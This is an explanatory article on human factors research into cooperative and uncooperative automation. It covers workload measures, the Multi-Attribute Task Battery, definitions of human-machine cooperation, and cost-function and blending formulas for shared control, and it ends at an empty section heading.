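# Cooperative and uncooperative automation: when machines support or withhold support from human operators

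## Operators, automated aids and the terms used to study them

Automation is the use of machines to do tasks that people once did themselves. An autopilot holds an aircraft's heading, and cruise control holds a car's speed. Few of these systems run entirely alone, and a person usually remains responsible for the result. Human factors research, a field between psychology and engineering, studies how that person's work changes when a machine takes over part of it. Much of this research concerns machines that fail and people who misjudge them. Cooperative and uncooperative automation is a narrower subject that covers how a machine helps or hinders the person who works with it. A machine may take over work when the person has too much of it. A machine with the same abilities may also withhold that help, provide it when it is of no use, or act against what the person is trying to do.

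The operator is the person responsible for a task that a machine shares or supports, and an automated aid is any machine function that takes over or supports part of that task. In *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, Comstock and Arnegard (1992) described for NASA a laboratory program in which the operator acts as a pilot. The operator uses a joystick to return a drifting cursor to a target at the centre of a screen. Now and then a voice in the headphones reads out a callsign and an instruction to retune one of the radios. When the callsign is the operator's own, the operator has to find the right radio and step its frequency to the new value. Calls for other aircraft need no answer, but the operator has to listen to them to know that. Each task is easy alone, but they interfere with each other because the cursor keeps drifting while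 the operator attends to the radio.

When an autopilot steers the cursor, the pilot no longer has to steer, but has to know whether the autopilot is on, notice if it stops keeping the cursor centred, and take the stick back in time. Lee and Seppelt write in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that automation generally changes the operator's tasks and adds new ones, and that the operator moves from controlling the process to supervising the automation that controls it. Automation also changes the information the operator gets. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on.

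### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. At the lowest level the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes one course of action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the tenth level the computer decides and acts, and ignores the person.

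Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. Information acquisition is gathering data; for example, an aid might pick the pilot's own callsign out of the radio traffic and highlight it. Information analysis is working something out from the data, such as where the cursor will be in five seconds. Decision selection is advising or choosing, such as prompting the pilot to finish the tuning before correcting the drift. Action implementation is carrying out the action, as the autopilot does when it moves the cursor. An aid can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. This autopilot, for example, fully controls the steering, but the pilot decides when to use it.

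Both schemes describe how tasks and authority are divided between operator and machine, not whether the machine's share helps the operator. If an engineer reverses the autopilot's output so that it drives the cursor outward, the autopilot has the same authority over the same stage. Its reliability, meaning how often it correctly does what it is meant to do, can also be perfect if the engineer meant the cursor to go outward. The scales also don't capture timing. An aid that tunes the radios only in quiet stretches and one that tunes them only when calls pile up may average out to the same level over an hour, but any pilot would prefer the second.

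### Workload and the NASA-TLX

To find out whether a machine helps, experimenters first measure how well the task is done, for example how far the cursor strays on average. This can mislead, because a pilot with a bad autopilot may hold the cursor just as close to the centre by working twice as hard. Experimenters are therefore also interested in workload, which is roughly how much of the operator's mental capacity a task takes up. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defines it as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. On this account, workload depends on the task's demands, the circumstances, and the operator's skill and perceptions, so two pilots with identical tracking scores can have quite different workloads.

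The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the questionnaire that came out of their work. After a task, the operator rates it on six scales from 0 to 100. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, for each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. NASA's manual gives the overall score as the weighted average

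$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating on scale $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The pilot in the example might produce these (invented) numbers:

| Scale | What the operator judges | Rating | Weight | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | thinking, looking, remembering | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Physical demand | pushing, pulling, controlling | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
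| Performance | own success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | how hard it was to reach that performance | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | irritation, stress, discouragement | 50 | 2 | 100 |

The products add up to 990, and the score is 66. The performance scale runs in the opposite direction from what most people expect, and the manual warns that the order has confused some of them.

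Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 55. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared this raw version with the original. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and about equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick", Hart concluded. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full procedure because it gives more insight while placing a reasonable burden on participants.

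Two of Hart's other cautions matter more for comparing machines. There is no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high, so a score of 66 means little unless it can be compared with, say, a 45 from the same pilots on the same task with a different autopilot. An infuriating autopilot can also affect how participants rate the next session, so the order in which they use the machines can affect the result. Hart also found that workload and performance can diverge in either direction. Watching a dull display for rare events looks undemanding but can receive very high workload ratings.

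### Situation awareness, trust and reliance

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written with military operations in mind, takes its definition from the engineer Mica Endsley, who distinguished three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The pilot sees the cursor moving left, realises that the autopilot has switched off, and foresees that the cursor will leave the target before the radio is tuned. A pilot can see the cursor move without reaching the other two levels. Endsley's meta-analysis found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. The relation between situation awareness and workload is much less settled. Hart's review found studies with positive, negative and no correlations, which is a good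 reason to measure the two separately.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, handing the task over to the agent. Trust can lead a person to intend to rely on the agent, but other factors can affect whether they do. A pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still steer by hand because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. A log of how often people used an aid is therefore fairly indirect evidence of trust.

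Lee and See adopt two terms for inappropriate reliance. Misuse is relying on automation for something it cannot do, and disuse is rejecting automation that could do the job, as some paper mill operators did with their automatic controllers. Both often stem from poor calibration, a mismatch between how much a person trusts the machine and what it can do. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's abilities warrant, and distrust is less. Calibration also lags because, as Lee and Seppelt report, trust often stays low for a while after automation performs badly, even once it works well again.

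The word "help" in the definition of trust matters for machines that work against people, because a machine can fail to help either by being incompetent or by being competent at something the operator does not want. Lee and See allow for this by including an agent's purpose, along with its performance and its process (how it works), among the things that trust rests on. A pilot would be mistaken to trust the reversed autopilot even though it does its job flawlessly.

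### Machines as teammates

Some researchers describe the operator and the machine as a team. In human-machine teaming, a person and a machine depend on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes teaming from human-machine interaction, which needs only an interface, and places human-machine collaboration between them. According to a National Academies committee, a machine can belong to a team if it has its own role and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. The committee adds that calling a machine a teammate does not make it human-like or take control away from people.

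Interdependence is demanding. The committee describes a study in which software served as one of three crew members controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages with its human teammates in a restricted form of English, but it did not anticipate what they needed to know. They had to ask, and the crew was slower to process its targets.

Both of these accounts of a team include a common goal, so they do not fit well with a machine that opposes its operator. The pilot and the reversed autopilot still act on the same cursor, and what each achieves still depends on the other, but they no longer share a goal.

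### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery and the microworld

Much of the experimental evidence on helpful and unhelpful machines comes from two kinds of laboratory setting. The Multi-Attribute Task Battery is the program behind the cursor example. Comstock and Arnegard put four tasks on one screen, each modelled on something an aircrew does:

- In monitoring, the participant watches two warning lights and four dials, and presses a key when a light changes or a pointer shifts away from its midpoint.
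- Tracking is the joystick task.
- In communications, the participant retunes radios on hearing the callsign NGT504 and ignores all others.
- In resource management, the participant keeps two fuel tanks at 2,500 units each while they drain, by default at 800 units a minute, by switching eight pumps on and off. Pumps can fail.

Tracking and resource management each have an automatic mode. A script controls the timing of events, so an experimenter can give every participant the same radio calls and pump failures, and can freeze the screen partway through to collect NASA-TLX ratings. Few studies need the whole battery. *Enhancing a Piloting Task Simulator* (2024) left out the fuel task so that participants could do better at the others within a single visit. Participants need not be trained pilots, which makes studies cheap to run but leaves some doubt about how far the results apply to professional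 crews.

A microworld is a simplified on-screen simulation of a workplace or task, such as running a small factory or containing a fire, that keeps changing whether or not the participant acts. It gives the experimenter less control over separate tasks than a task battery does, but it lets consequences build up, since a resource spent early is missing later. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a simulation of roughly this kind. Thirty people worked on a changing control task, and the experimenters varied whether the person or the computer watched the displays, drew up the options, chose among them and carried out the choice. Automating the last step helped performance most, at least while the automation worked. When person and computer drew up the options jointly, they did worse than either did alone, so apparent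 assistance can make performance worse. When the computer did the choosing, workload fell and situation awareness rose while performance improved only slightly, so measuring performance alone would have missed most of the effect.

In either setting, researchers can keep the task and the machine's capability the same and vary only how the machine uses that capability. In a cooperative condition, the machine acts to make the operator's task easier or the joint result better. In an uncooperative condition, it could help but instead withholds or mistimes its support, or opposes the operator. The baseline is a neutral condition, in which the operator does the same task with no support or interference from the machine. Comparing the three conditions can show what changes when the machine helps, stays out or interferes.

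## What counts as cooperation by a machine

Experimenters who build a reversed autopilot know it belongs in the uncooperative condition because they designed it that way, but someone assessing a machine built by others needs a definition of cooperation. Researchers have offered several, and they disagree about whether making the operator's work easier is enough or the machine must also give something up.

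### Agents that interfere with each other

Much of the research on human-machine cooperation starts from a definition by the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc. *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace* (Guiost, Debernard and colleagues) quotes this definition, under which two agents (people or machines) cooperate if they meet two conditions. First, each has goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Second, each tries to manage this interference to make the individual activities, or the common task if there is one, easier.

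Interference can help as well as hinder. It is negative when the pilot pushes the cursor left while the autopilot pushes it right, and positive when a warning light shows the pilot that the wrong radio is selected. *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, which applies Hoc's framework to cars, gives mutual conflict as an example of negative interference and mutual control as an example of positive interference.

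Hoc's conditions don't require a shared goal, so they cover more than human-machine teaming does. They also allow for some asymmetry between the agents. This matters because the operator often does most of the work of managing interference between them. But an autopilot isn't cooperative just because a pilot has learned to work around its inflexibility. To judge the machine, an assessor has to look at how the machine itself manages interference.

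A machine can manage interference between its actions and the operator's on several timescales. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, summarises Hoc's three levels of cooperation. Cooperation in action deals with interference as it happens, for example when the autopilot eases off as the pilot takes the stick. Cooperation in planning settles goals and roles, such as who steers during radio calls. Meta-cooperation builds up over longer experience, as the agents develop a common code and models of each other.

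Millot and Lemoine (1998), in *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, adopt nearly the same definition and distinguish two abilities that cooperation requires. Know-how is the ability to solve the problem alone, and know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to manage interference and make the other agent's goals easier to reach. An autopilot that keeps the cursor centred has know-how. To relieve the pilot during a radio call, it must also detect the call and hand the stick back smoothly.

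Millot and Lemoine add that the machine needs a suitable place in the organisation. In a vertical structure, the operator is in charge and the machine gives advice. In a horizontal structure, both can act on the process and they divide the tasks. Millot and Lemoine evaluated these structures and found that choosing one was not enough to produce real cooperation, so we can't tell whether a machine cooperates just from who is allowed to do what.

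### Three forms of cooperation in one air traffic tool

In *Cooperative work* (1991), the sociologist Kjeld Schmidt classified cooperation differently, by what each agent contributes. In augmentative cooperation, agents with the same skills divide a task that is too large for one of them, as when an aid tunes every other radio call for the pilot. In debative cooperation, agents with the same skills do the same task and compare results, as when an aid checks the pilot's tuning. In integrative cooperation, agents with different skills do different parts of the task, as when an aid turns garbled speech into text and the pilot decides what to do about it.

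A single machine can do all three. Guiost and colleagues describe a tool for air traffic controllers, who work in pairs. A planning controller looks for aircraft on conflicting paths, and an executive controller changes their courses. With an earlier tool from the same laboratory, controllers sometimes struggled to resolve conflicts because their strategies clashed with those the tool proposed. In the new version, the controllers group the conflicting aircraft on a shared screen and enter a strategy, such as which aircraft to turn. A program called STAR can complete the picture of the conflict and calculate a trajectory that follows their strategy. The executive controller then decides whether to let the program send the instructions.

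Guiost and colleagues classify the joint work on the screen as augmentative, the program's additions to the controllers' picture as debative, and the calculation from a human strategy as integrative. Professional controllers tried the tool with twice the real traffic load. The conflict alert never went off, and the paper reports that workload fell. The controllers had all three forms at once, so the trial can't show which helped. The two tools differ mainly in know-how-to-cooperate, though. The newer program works within the controllers' strategy, while the older one proposed its own.

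### Coordination and cooperation

Chiou (2016), in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, objects that Hoc defines cooperation without explicitly including goals. This is a little unfair, since the first condition of Hoc's definition mentions goals. But Hoc does not consider whether the goals conflict or whether either agent gives anything up, and Chiou makes both central. The dissertation defines coordination as managing dependencies, and cooperation as compromising one's own goals and self-interest for the sake of shared goals and the collective interest.

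Chiou illustrates the difference with two payoff matrices from game theory. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives the operator's payoff followed by the machine's. In the first game, the operator and the machine have to end up on the same radio channel.

| | Machine uses channel 1 | Machine uses channel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator uses channel 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Operator uses channel 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

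Neither gains by misleading the other, so a message saying "channel 1" solves the problem. This is pure coordination.

In the second game, the operator and the machine run separate fuel systems, and each has a spare pump that the other could use. If neither lends a pump, each scores 2 points. When one lends a pump, the lender loses 2 points and the borrower gains 3.

| | Machine lends | Machine keeps |
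| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator lends | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Operator keeps | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each scores 2 points more by keeping its pump, whatever the other does. But every loan adds 1 point to the joint total, which is 6 if both lend and 4 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a message no longer solves the problem, because an agent that has promised to lend still scores more by keeping its pump. The operator who lends first has to trust the machine. Chiou then compared an agent that readily shared resources with one that held them back.

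The two definitions classify an ordinary autopilot differently. Under Hoc's definition, it cooperates once it manages the interference, for instance by yielding the stick at the right moment. Under Chiou's, it only coordinates, because it gives up nothing by keeping the cursor centred. A machine can make a sacrifice in Chiou's sense only if its designers have given it a score or a job of its own, as they might with a delivery robot that has deadlines to meet and shares a lift with nurses. Hoc's definition is more useful for an aid whose whole purpose is to support one operator, while Chiou's is better suited to machines with work of their own, whose self-interest can conflict with the joint result.

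### Requirements for a team player

A machine that helps at one moment may still be hard to work with for an hour. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, start from how people work together and name four requirements:

- The participants enter into a "Basic Compact", an agreement, often unspoken, to work together towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination.
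- They can predict one another's actions reasonably well.
- They can direct one another, changing what the others do as priorities shift.
- They maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share.

Under the Compact, participants may drop out, but they must signal that they are doing so. Klein and colleagues give the example of drivers rushing someone to hospital, who may switch on their emergency blinkers to show that they will no longer drive predictably. Common ground also takes continual work. At an army exercise, a brigade commander saw an important event on the shared display but could not tell whether a staff member had noticed it, and had to phone to find out.

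Their ten challenges turn these requirements into demands on software. An agent has to keep to the Compact, model what the others are trying to do, be predictable, accept direction, make its own status and intentions obvious, and interpret the signals of others. It also has to negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help direct attention to what matters, and keep the effort of coordinating low. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, list only two requirements, that operators can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and that they can redirect it.

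Some of these demands conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's working style becomes harder to predict, and Klein and colleagues suggest that operators may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Communication can also burden the operator, so more interaction does not always improve cooperation. An alarm with a rigid threshold tends to go off either too late or too early, and therefore too often. Rauffet describes a "blind" team, in which the machine shares too little information, and a "rogue" team, in which the machine intrudes so much that it raises the operator's workload.

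### Raising autonomy without supporting interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) argue in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* that making a machine more autonomous while neglecting its interdependence with the people it works with can make the team worse. They tested this with 24 students at Delft University of Technology. Each student played a computer game with a software agent, in which the two had to fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The student and the agent could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent made no errors, but the only thing it told its partner was when it had finished a task.

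Every student played four versions. In version 1 the student had to tell the agent to take each step, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block. Version 2 merged some of these steps into single commands. In version 3 the student could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose which rooms to search. In version 4 the student only told it to achieve the goal, and the agent also decided which block to get.

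As the agent's autonomy rose, the students gave fewer commands and found it less demanding to work with. They also became less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Coordination was worst in version 4, where the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often than in any other version. Version 4 also accounted for almost all the time the pair wasted holding blocks of the same colour. When asked which team had performed best, 63% chose version 3 and 17% chose version 4. One student's reason for preferring version 3 was "automatic, but still have control".

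The evidence on overall performance is weaker. Average completion time improved with autonomy and then got worse at the top level, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). They note that 83% of the students were fastest in a version other than version 4, but 75% would be expected if all four versions were equally good. The wasted effort was also partly a result of the design, since only in version 4 could the agent choose a colour for itself. No version gave the fully autonomous agent a way to share what it had seen, so the experiment can't show that sharing would have fixed the problem. It does show that an agent can get in its partner's way without making any errors of its own.

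### Reliability, capability, autonomy and obedience

People often praise a machine for one of these four qualities as if it amounted to cooperation, but each can come without it.

The reversed autopilot is perfectly reliable but works against the pilot. An aid can also be cooperative though somewhat unreliable, for example if it takes over radio calls whenever the pilot is overloaded but mistunes the radio for one in twenty. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious the consequences of a mistuned radio are.

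Capable automation can even hide a problem from its operators. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for uneven lift when ice forms on a wing. It can do this well, but the crew can't see it compensating, so they may learn of the problem only when the automation is close to its limit. They then take over late and unprepared. A less capable system that disconnected early with a clear warning might leave them better off.

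A machine can be autonomous or obedient without being cooperative. In version 4 of the Delft game, the agent needed no supervision but obstructed its partner the most. In version 1, the agent did only what it was told, one step at a time, and the students found it the most demanding to work with. Klein and colleagues want agents that can negotiate goals when the situation changes, which an agent that carries out every order as given can't do.

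### Six behaviours of one cursor aid

These distinctions make it possible to sort a machine's behaviour by asking four questions in order.

1. Does the machine have a part in the task at that moment? If the operator has switched it off, or the designers gave it no role, it is neutral.
2. Could it have given support, with the equipment, information and authority it had? If a fault prevented it, it is broken. If it never had the means, it is simply limited.
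3. Did it help? If it could have helped and did nothing, it withheld support. If it added to the operator's work or undid it, that was opposing action.
4. Did the help come when the operator needed it? If not, it was mistimed. If so, the machine cooperated.

The table applies them to an aid that can steer the cursor for a pilot who has to retune a radio, and shows that a small change in circumstances can change the label.

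| What the aid does | Label | What would change the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes over the steering when the call arrives and returns the stick after tuning | Cooperative | If the pilot has to check it so often that it saves no work, it no longer helps |
| Stays out, because the pilot has switched it off | Neutral | If the pilot has switched it on for the call, staying out is withheld support |
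| Helps late, taking over only after the pilot has finished tuning | Mistimed support | If it has no means of detecting the call sooner, it is limited |
| Pushes the cursor away from the target, as programmed | Opposing action | If a crossed wire reverses a correct command, it is broken |
| Refuses openly, displaying "not steering" although it could steer | Withheld support | If a failed sensor keeps it from steering, the message reports a fault |
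| Stops steering because of a fault and gives no warning | Broken | If a rule in its program stops it during calls, it withholds support |

The last two rows show that cooperation and candour are different. The aid that refuses openly gives the pilot no help, but it signals that it has dropped out, as the Compact requires, so the pilot can take the stick at once. The aid that fails silently is not uncooperative in any useful sense, since no one designed it to withhold help. It may still be the more dangerous of the two, because the pilot keeps tuning the radio while the cursor drifts away.

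One episode is rarely enough to tell whether an aid has failed silently or is silently withholding support, because both look the same to the pilot. Over many trials, an assessor could check whether the aid drops out mainly during radio calls, when help is most useful. That would suggest that it is programmed to withhold support, but a fault that occurs only when the computer is busy would produce the same pattern. To tell which it is, the assessor would need to examine the program or its design documents. The distinction matters because a repair would fix a fault but would not change a machine designed to withhold support.

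Whether a machine cooperates is a separate question from whether it should override or refuse its operator. An aid that stops a pilot from steering into a mountain opposes the pilot's action but improves the joint result.

### Tool or teammate

All of these definitions use words that normally describe people. Hoc's agents "try" to manage interference, and Klein's team players enter an agreement. A cursor aid doesn't try or agree in the way a co-pilot does, and some researchers think this vocabulary misleads designers and operators. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a long-standing critic of the teammate metaphor, prefers to see machines as tools that leave people in control and responsible.

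As Chiou summarises their argument, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass held that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may reject them as members of a team. Better engineering would not solve this, because it can't change how people expect a teammate to behave.

Klein and colleagues, who favour the team metaphor, give some support to the worry. They note that people often predict their teammates by imagining how they themselves would think, and that this seldom works with machines. Calling a machine a teammate encourages this mistake, and knowing better is not enough to prevent it. Chiou cites research by Leila Takayama suggesting that people can believe on reflection that a robot is an object and still respond to it in the moment as if it were an agent.

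One approach is to give machines the shared mental models they lack. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues did this with robots in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, aiming to improve the performance of human-robot teams. Chiou doubts that a machine needs such models. Some research on human teams questions whether shared knowledge predicts how well a team performs, and proposes measuring how its members communicate and coordinate. An experimenter can measure communication and coordination whether or not one of the members has a mind.

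The word "agent" can also be used without implying a mind. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais model the operator and the autopilot as agents in a Petri net, a diagram of possible states and the actions that lead from one to the next. The diagram can show a conflict between them as a deadlock, a state from which no further action is possible, without assuming that the autopilot has intentions.

A definition of cooperation can likewise use the machine's behaviour and its design goal. Behaviour is what an observer can record, such as when the aid steers, in which direction, and how that affects the pilot's workload and the cursor. The design goal is what the engineers built the aid to bring about. Chiou defines a goal as a mental representation of a desired state that guides action through repeated tests against that state, controls the choice of actions, and determines what counts as success. Without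 the word "mental", even a simple autopilot meets most of this definition, since it repeatedly compares the cursor's position with the target and acts on the difference, although it has very little choice of action.

Both criteria are needed. An autopilot with a crossed wire would count as an opponent if it were judged only by its behaviour, and any aid its makers meant to be helpful would count as cooperative if it were judged only by its design goal, however much work it created. With both, an experimenter can call a machine cooperative without attributing goodwill to it, which answers the part of the objection about the definition.

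However "cooperative" is defined, operators may understand it differently. A pilot who thinks of the autopilot as a teammate may expect it to notice that the pilot is struggling, but an autopilot that can't detect this won't respond. The case for calling a machine a tool is therefore strongest in the cockpit and the manual, where a wrong expectation can cause an accident. Researchers can keep the narrower meaning of "cooperative" in the laboratory.

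## Expressing a machine's degree of cooperation as a formula

Words such as "cooperative" and "opposing" sort machines into groups, but an engineer who wants an autopilot to help slightly more, or an experimenter who wants one that hinders slightly, needs something to adjust. Control engineers usually specify a machine's behaviour with a cost function. This is a formula that assigns a number to each action the machine could take, and the machine takes the action with the lowest number. For an autopilot that holds a cursor on a target, a common choice is

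$$J = q e^2 + r u^2$$

where $e$ is the error (how far the cursor is from the target), $u$ is the autopilot's push, and $q$ and $r$ are weights that the engineer chooses. Squaring makes a miss to the left count as much as an equal miss to the right, and makes large misses count disproportionately. If $q$ is large compared with $r$, the autopilot pushes hard to keep the cursor centred. If $r$ is large, it saves effort and lets the cursor wander.

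This formula has no term for the pilot. An autopilot that follows it may help the pilot, but only because the two happen to have the same target. To make the autopilot help by design, the engineer has to add a term for the pilot's error or effort.

### Whose error and whose effort

Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, classified interactions between two agents, human or robot, whose movements affect each other. They started from evidence that people move in ways that keep both error and effort low, and based the classification on which errors and efforts each agent's cost function includes.

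| Type of interaction | What each agent keeps low | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-activity | Its own error and effort | A surgical robot that keeps the surgeon's tool inside a set region |
| Collaboration | Its own error and effort, plus the partner's | Two people who work out together how to move a table |
| Competition | Its own error and effort, minus the partner's | Arm wrestling |
| Assistance, or "master-slave" | The master: its own error and effort. The slave: only the master's | An exoskeleton that amplifies its wearer's strength |
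| Education | The student: its own error and effort. The teacher: the student's error and the teacher's own effort | A rehabilitation robot that corrects a stroke patient's movement only as needed |

Jarrassé and colleagues use "cooperation" only for assistance and education, where the roles are unequal and set in advance. In their formulas, collaboration and competition differ only in the sign of the partner's terms. In education, the teacher limits its own effort, which is useful because stroke patients recover movement only when they try to move themselves. Minimizing the operator's work is therefore not always the best support, and a designer may want a machine that helps less as the operator improves.

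Jarrassé and colleagues used the formulas to simulate two people holding the same object and moving it two metres to a target. In the assistance version, the slave's effort (the square of its force, added up over the movement) was 2.7 times the master's. In the collaboration version, the two made similar efforts and arrived sooner. In the education version, the teacher spent 0.75 times as much effort as a hardworking student and 3.59 times as much as a lazy one. The teacher's cost function was the same both times, so an observer who judged by effort alone would have wrongly concluded that the teacher's attitude had changed.

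In another simulation, each person had a different target and minimised only their own error and effort. Neither cost function included a term for hindering the other person, but the difference in targets alone was enough to make them oppose each other. The movement took over 20% longer than in the earlier simulations, and the two were still pushing against each other with about half a newton after the object came to rest.

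These calculations use invented people. The framework leaves out mistakes in judging what the partner is doing and ignores the partners' past interactions, but it does give engineers a way to produce each type of behaviour on purpose.

### One number for a drifting cursor

A smaller example can be worked by hand. A cursor drifts to the right at $d = 2$ units per second. The machine adds a push $u$ in the same units, with a negative push going left, and the operator has to cancel whatever drift remains, $d + u$. The machine picks $u$ to minimise

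$$w(d+u)^2 + ru^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the drift left to the operator, and $r = 2$ is the price of the machine's own effort. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so $2w(d+u) + 2ru = 0$, which gives

$$u = -\frac{wd}{w+r}, \qquad d + u = \frac{rd}{w+r} = \frac{4}{w+2}$$

| Weight $w$ | Machine's push | Drift the operator must cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.2 to the left | 0.8 |
| 0 | none | 2.0 |
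| −0.75 | 1.2 to the right | 3.2 |

With $w = 3$ the machine is cooperative and takes over 60% of the work. It leaves the rest because, at these weights, removing more of the drift would raise the total cost. With $w = 0$ the operator's work has no effect on the cost, so the machine saves effort by staying still. The operator then has exactly as much to do as in a neutral condition, but the machine is switched on, able to help and withholding support. With $w = -0.75$ the cost falls as the operator's work increases, so the machine uses effort to add drift. The motor and the reliability are the same in all three cases.

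The scale is not symmetric about zero. The machines at $w = 3$ and $w = -0.75$ push equally hard in opposite directions, and a little further below zero the operator's task becomes impossible. The operator must cancel 8 units at $w = -1.5$ and 40 at $w = -1.9$.

The formula divides by zero at $w = -2$. The weight on $u^2$ in the full expression is $w + r$. When this sum is positive, the cost plotted against the push is a U-shaped curve with a lowest point. When it is zero, the curve becomes a sloping straight line with no lowest point. When it is negative, the U turns upside down and the formula returns the top of the curve. For $w = -3$ it gives a push of 6 to the left, which has the highest cost of any push. A real machine searching for the lowest cost would instead push as hard as its motor allowed. So $w + r$ must stay positive, and anyone building a deliberately obstructive machine would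 be wise to cap its force as well.

Dividing through by $r$ turns the operator's share into $d/(1 + w/r)$, so only the ratio $w/r$ matters, and a weight of 3 cannot be interpreted without knowing the effort penalty $r$. An aid that barely helps may have a small $w$ or a large $r$, and its pushes look the same either way. If $r$ is large because the motor is weak or the battery is nearly flat, the aid is limited, but if an engineer simply set it high, the aid is withholding support.

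A fixed $w$ can't describe mistimed support either, because the weight has to vary with time, for example 3 in quiet stretches and 0 during radio calls.

### Shared control and blending

In the drift example, the two pushes simply add. Shared control is the general name for arrangements in which operator and machine act on the same control at the same time, for example on a steering wheel with a motor in it or the stick of a force-feedback autopilot. Many designs combine the two commands by a weighted sum, called blending:

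$$u = \alpha u_h + (1-\alpha)u_m$$

where $u_h$ is the human's command, $u_m$ the machine's, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the operator's joypad and the robot's obstacle-avoidance program contribute equally to the robot's speed and direction. Designers of powered wheelchairs have adopted the rule widely, and according to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) much of the research consists of devising ways to set the weights. Switching control back and forth is a special case of blending, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out, because $\alpha$ can jump between 0 and 1.

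It is tempting to read $1 - \alpha$ as the machine's degree of cooperation, but like the levels of automation it only measures authority.

Blending works badly when the operator and the machine aim at different targets. Suppose the operator wants the cursor at position 0, the machine steers for position 10, and each commands a speed equal to the remaining distance to its own target. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the cursor stops at 5. To hold it at 0, the operator has to keep commanding a speed of 10 to the left while the machine is on. With $\alpha = 0.8$ the cursor stops at 2, and a steady command of 2.5 to the left holds it at 0. Blending can also be dangerous. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the machine steers right, the averaged command drives the chair into the pillar. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) warns more generally that a blended action may be worse than following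 either party.

One remedy is to let $\alpha$ depend on signs of disagreement. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it works, the person gets more control when their command diverges from the robot's, when the robot's program is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard. The weight changes smoothly so that the person has time to react. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a driving-aid controller with a "cooperativeness indicator", which multiplies the driver's steering input by the machine's and adds up the product over a short interval. A negative result gives the driver most of the authority, and a positive one lets the machine do more of the work. For the drifting cursor, the pushes of 0.8 and 1.2 in the same direction multiply to 0.96, and the opposed pushes of 3.2 and 1.2 multiply to −3.84.

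Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, also uses the car's movement to determine who is leading. Wada multiplies each side's torque on the wheel by the car's sideways speed and averages the result over a short window. If both results are clearly positive, the driver leads and the machine cooperates. If the driver's is positive and the machine's is negative, the driver leads and the machine resists. Wada concedes that when the machine leads, it is difficult to tell whether the driver is cooperating or resisting.

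Both measures compare direction at a single moment, so a driver and a steering aid can appear to agree when they are turning the same way for different reasons. For example, both may turn left, the driver to overtake and the aid to avoid a pothole, and the disagreement shows up only when one of them turns back.

### Games between a driver and a steering aid

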